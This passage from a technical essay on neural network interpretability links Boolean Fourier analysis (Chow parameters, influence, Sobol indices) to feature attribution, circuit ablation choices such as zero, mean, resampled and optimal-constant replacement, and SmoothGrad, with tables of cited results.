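The theorem also requires every pattern to occur. A categorical feature with five values becomes five binary features, exactly one of which is on, so most patterns are impossible. Of the six datasets that Ferrere and colleagues use, only Entacmaea, a set of protein measurements with 13 binary features, contains all 8,192 patterns. When patterns are missing, many expansions fit the data equally well. Ferrere and colleagues then choose one by regression with combined lasso and ridge penalties, using terms of at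 most two features. They call this a heuristic and note that there is no agreed rule for choosing the best expansion.

These short expansions had an R² between 0.66 and 1.00 and took at most about two minutes to compute on a laptop. The R² is for the data used to fit the regression, and a high value doesn't mean the underlying model is good. On one protein dataset, the expansion reached 0.97 for a tree ensemble that scored only 0.59.

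On all six datasets, this method and SHAP gave similar rankings and scores to the tree ensembles' ten most important features. Part of that agreement comes from the scoring used in the comparison, which divides each term equally among its features, as Shapley values do. Ferrere and colleagues also found close agreement with TreeHFD, which computes a similar decomposition for trees, but they made that comparison only on Entacmaea. All patterns are equally common in that dataset, so the new blocks are the ordinary products and the comparison doesn't test how the method handles correlation. The agreement with SHAP on the other datasets is more informative, although the paper gives no numerical measure of it.

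### What counts as removed

An experimenter can replace an absent component's output with zero, its mean over a dataset, or its value on another random prompt (resampling). Counterfactual replacement uses the component's value on a matching prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

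*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its mean and its variation around that mean. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions from two heads, A and B. Head A always contributes 5, and head B contributes +1 or −1 depending on the prompt. Their influences, averaged over prompts, are as follows.

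| Replacement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.25 |
| Resampled | 0 | 0.5 |

Zero replacement ranks A far above B, while mean replacement and resampling reverse the order. Resampling gives B twice the score that mean replacement does, because the inserted value varies as well as the original.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero replacement destroys the information. Three search algorithms based on resampling found exactly the connections needed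 under resampling, but not exactly those needed under zero replacement.

Two studies measured how much the choice of replacement affects rankings in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared component scores under several replacements with scores under counterfactual replacement. Gong and colleagues measured how well ablating single heads identifies the known backup heads, using a score where 0.5 is chance.

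| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores (Li and Janson) | Detection of backup heads (Gong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 0.691 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | Not tested |

Gong and colleagues' method scored at least 0.941 under every replacement they tried, so comparing the model with and without the name movers mattered more than the choice of replacement.

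Li and Janson's proposed repair is to use an optimal constant as the replacement, meaning the one that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average. They find it by gradient descent. They argue that a replacement does damage in two ways: it deletes information about the input, and it may insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The optimal constant is meant to reduce spoofing. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Resampling, for example, inserts many different values, and their average damage can't be lower than that of the best single value.

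For the median component, replacement with the optimal constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero replacement, 33 per cent as much as mean replacement and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore comes from the inserted value rather than the lost information. Finding the optimal constant requires a separate optimisation for each component. Influence also requires a constant that works across many masks, but the best value for a head may depend on which other heads are missing.

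The choice of replacement also affects which circuit scores best. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, edited published circuits to produce competitors of equal size. They ranked these by the usual score, which compares a circuit's output distribution with the full model's, and checked whether the higher-ranked circuit also matched more of the model's answers on new prompts. On a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, the circuit that matched fewer answers ranked higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs under resampling and 53.4 per cent under zero replacement.

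Zero replacement isn't always the worst choice. On the name task, among pairs that included the published circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9 per cent under mean replacement and only 3.9 per cent under zero replacement. Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure the answers on new prompts, which probably favours resampling in these comparisons but doesn't explain the gap between mean and zero. When they restored some of the original signals around the circuits, 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings reversed, so the altered surroundings were part of the cause.

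Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement to suit the task. Zero replacement is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean replacement if it should include only what selects the right name. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero because mean replacement barely separated groups of heads in preliminary tests, while Kim and colleagues use averages over 100 other images because zeros could push the model into unfamiliar states. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't comparable.

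### Activations that vary in size

An on/off record doesn't distinguish a barely active neuron from a strongly active one. If a ReLU neuron's summed input follows a standard normal distribution, knowing whether the neuron is on explains only 47 per cent of the variance in its output, and scores computed from on/off patterns can't recover the rest.

For independent inputs of any kind, we can avoid thresholds by replacing each Fourier term with a function. Ferrere and colleagues restate Wassily Hoeffding's result from 1948, which writes f as a sum of uncorrelated terms f_S, one for each set of inputs. The term for a single input is

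fᵢ = E[f | Xᵢ] − E[f],

which is how far the expected output moves once we know Xᵢ. The term for a pair is the expected output given both inputs, minus the two single terms and the overall average. Larger sets follow the same pattern.

If Xᵢ is a fair ±1 switch, then E[f | xᵢ] = f̂(∅) + f̂({i})xᵢ, so fᵢ is f̂({i})xᵢ and its variance is the squared Chow parameter. For any distribution of Xᵢ, the first-order Sobol index is the variance of fᵢ divided by the variance of f. The total Sobol index, which Fel and colleagues used to rank words and image regions, is the summed variances of all terms that involve Xᵢ, divided by the variance of f. That sum equals the influence for fair switches and the variance-based influence for switches with unequal probabilities.

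No step requires the inputs to have a continuous distribution or one of a particular shape, but the inputs must be independent. The first-order index does not keep the sign of the Chow parameter, but with continuous inputs it may detect an effect that correlation misses. For example, if f = X² and X is continuous and distributed symmetrically around zero, the correlation is zero, while the first-order index is 1.

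### Gradients and Gaussian noise

For normally distributed inputs, there is a direct link between Chow parameters and gradients. Let X be a standard normal variable with density q(x). The slope of the density is q′(x) = −x · q(x), so integration by parts gives

E[f′(X)] = ∫ f′(x)q(x)dx = −∫ f(x)q′(x)dx = E[f(X) · X].

With several independent inputs, the same calculation applies to each one separately, so the average gradient with respect to Xᵢ equals the correlation of the output with Xᵢ. This matches the rule for binary inputs, where the average of Dᵢf equals E[f(x) · xᵢ].

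SmoothGrad, a common attribution method, adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and averages the gradients. If the input is a and the noise has standard deviation s, the score for feature i is

E[∂f/∂xᵢ at a + sZ] = E[f(a + sZ) · Zᵢ]/s.

SmoothGrad is thus a Chow parameter, divided by s, of the function that maps the noise Z to the output. This holds even if the network's activations aren't normally distributed, because the experimenter generates the noise. Like the ablation rate, the noise level s affects what is measured. SmoothGrad tests the network's behaviour close to a when s is small and over a wider region when s is large.

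Opposite effects cancel in the average gradient, as they do in Chow parameters. For f = X₁X₂ with noise centred on zero, both average gradients are zero although the output depends on both inputs. Squaring the gradient before averaging prevents this. For binary inputs, the mean squared gradient equals the variance of all terms involving Xᵢ, which the total Sobol index measures. For Gaussian inputs, the mean squared gradient is at least as large as this variance, by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, and can be much larger. For example, sin(10X) has a variance of about 0.5 but a mean squared gradient of about 50, because the function oscillates rapidly and so has steep slopes.

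The formula requires a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere, such as a ReLU network. It fails for the class label of a threshold neuron, because sign(X) has a correlation of about 0.8 with X but a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump. For such outputs, an experimenter can use the correlation itself.

### Which theorems survive

The table shows which of the earlier results hold after each change. Where influence appears, it is the variance-based version.

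| Result | Unequal probabilities | Correlated features | Different replacement value | Independent continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared terms add up to the variance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removal bound | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise stability formula and bounds on high-degree weight | Yes, if noise redraws each switch at rate p | No | Yes, if noise acts on the masks | Yes, if noise redraws each input |
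| Chow's theorem for a threshold neuron | Yes | Yes, for patterns that occur | Yes, for masks on its direct inputs | Yes, using correlations with the inputs |
| Kahn–Kalai–Linial and Friedgut theorems | Yes, with worse constants | No | Yes | No |

The theorems hold for any replacement value, because each value defines a function of the masks. But they don't relate the scores obtained with different replacement values. With resampling, both runs in a flip test should use the same replacement prompts, since otherwise the change of prompt adds to the measured influence.

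The removal bound can fail when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons, x₁ and x₂, always agree and the output equals x₁. Redrawing either neuron from its distribution given the other never changes its value, so each has an influence of zero. Yet removing both loses all information about the output.

For unequal probabilities, O'Donnell's textbook proves a version of Friedgut's theorem in which the junta has at most (1/λ)^(O(I/ε)) features, where λ is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The base of the exponential is 2 at p = 0.5 but 20 at p = 0.95, which further loosens an already weak guarantee.

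Both theorems can fail for continuous inputs, which have no smallest probability λ. Suppose the output is +1 if at least one of n inputs exceeds a threshold, which each does with probability 1/n, and −1 otherwise. For large n, the total influence stays near 1.47 and the variance near 0.93. Every input has the same influence, about 1.47/n, so none has the extra logarithmic factor in the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem. A short list of inputs is not enough to predict the output either, since even a rule that checks half of them is wrong about 24 per cent of the time.
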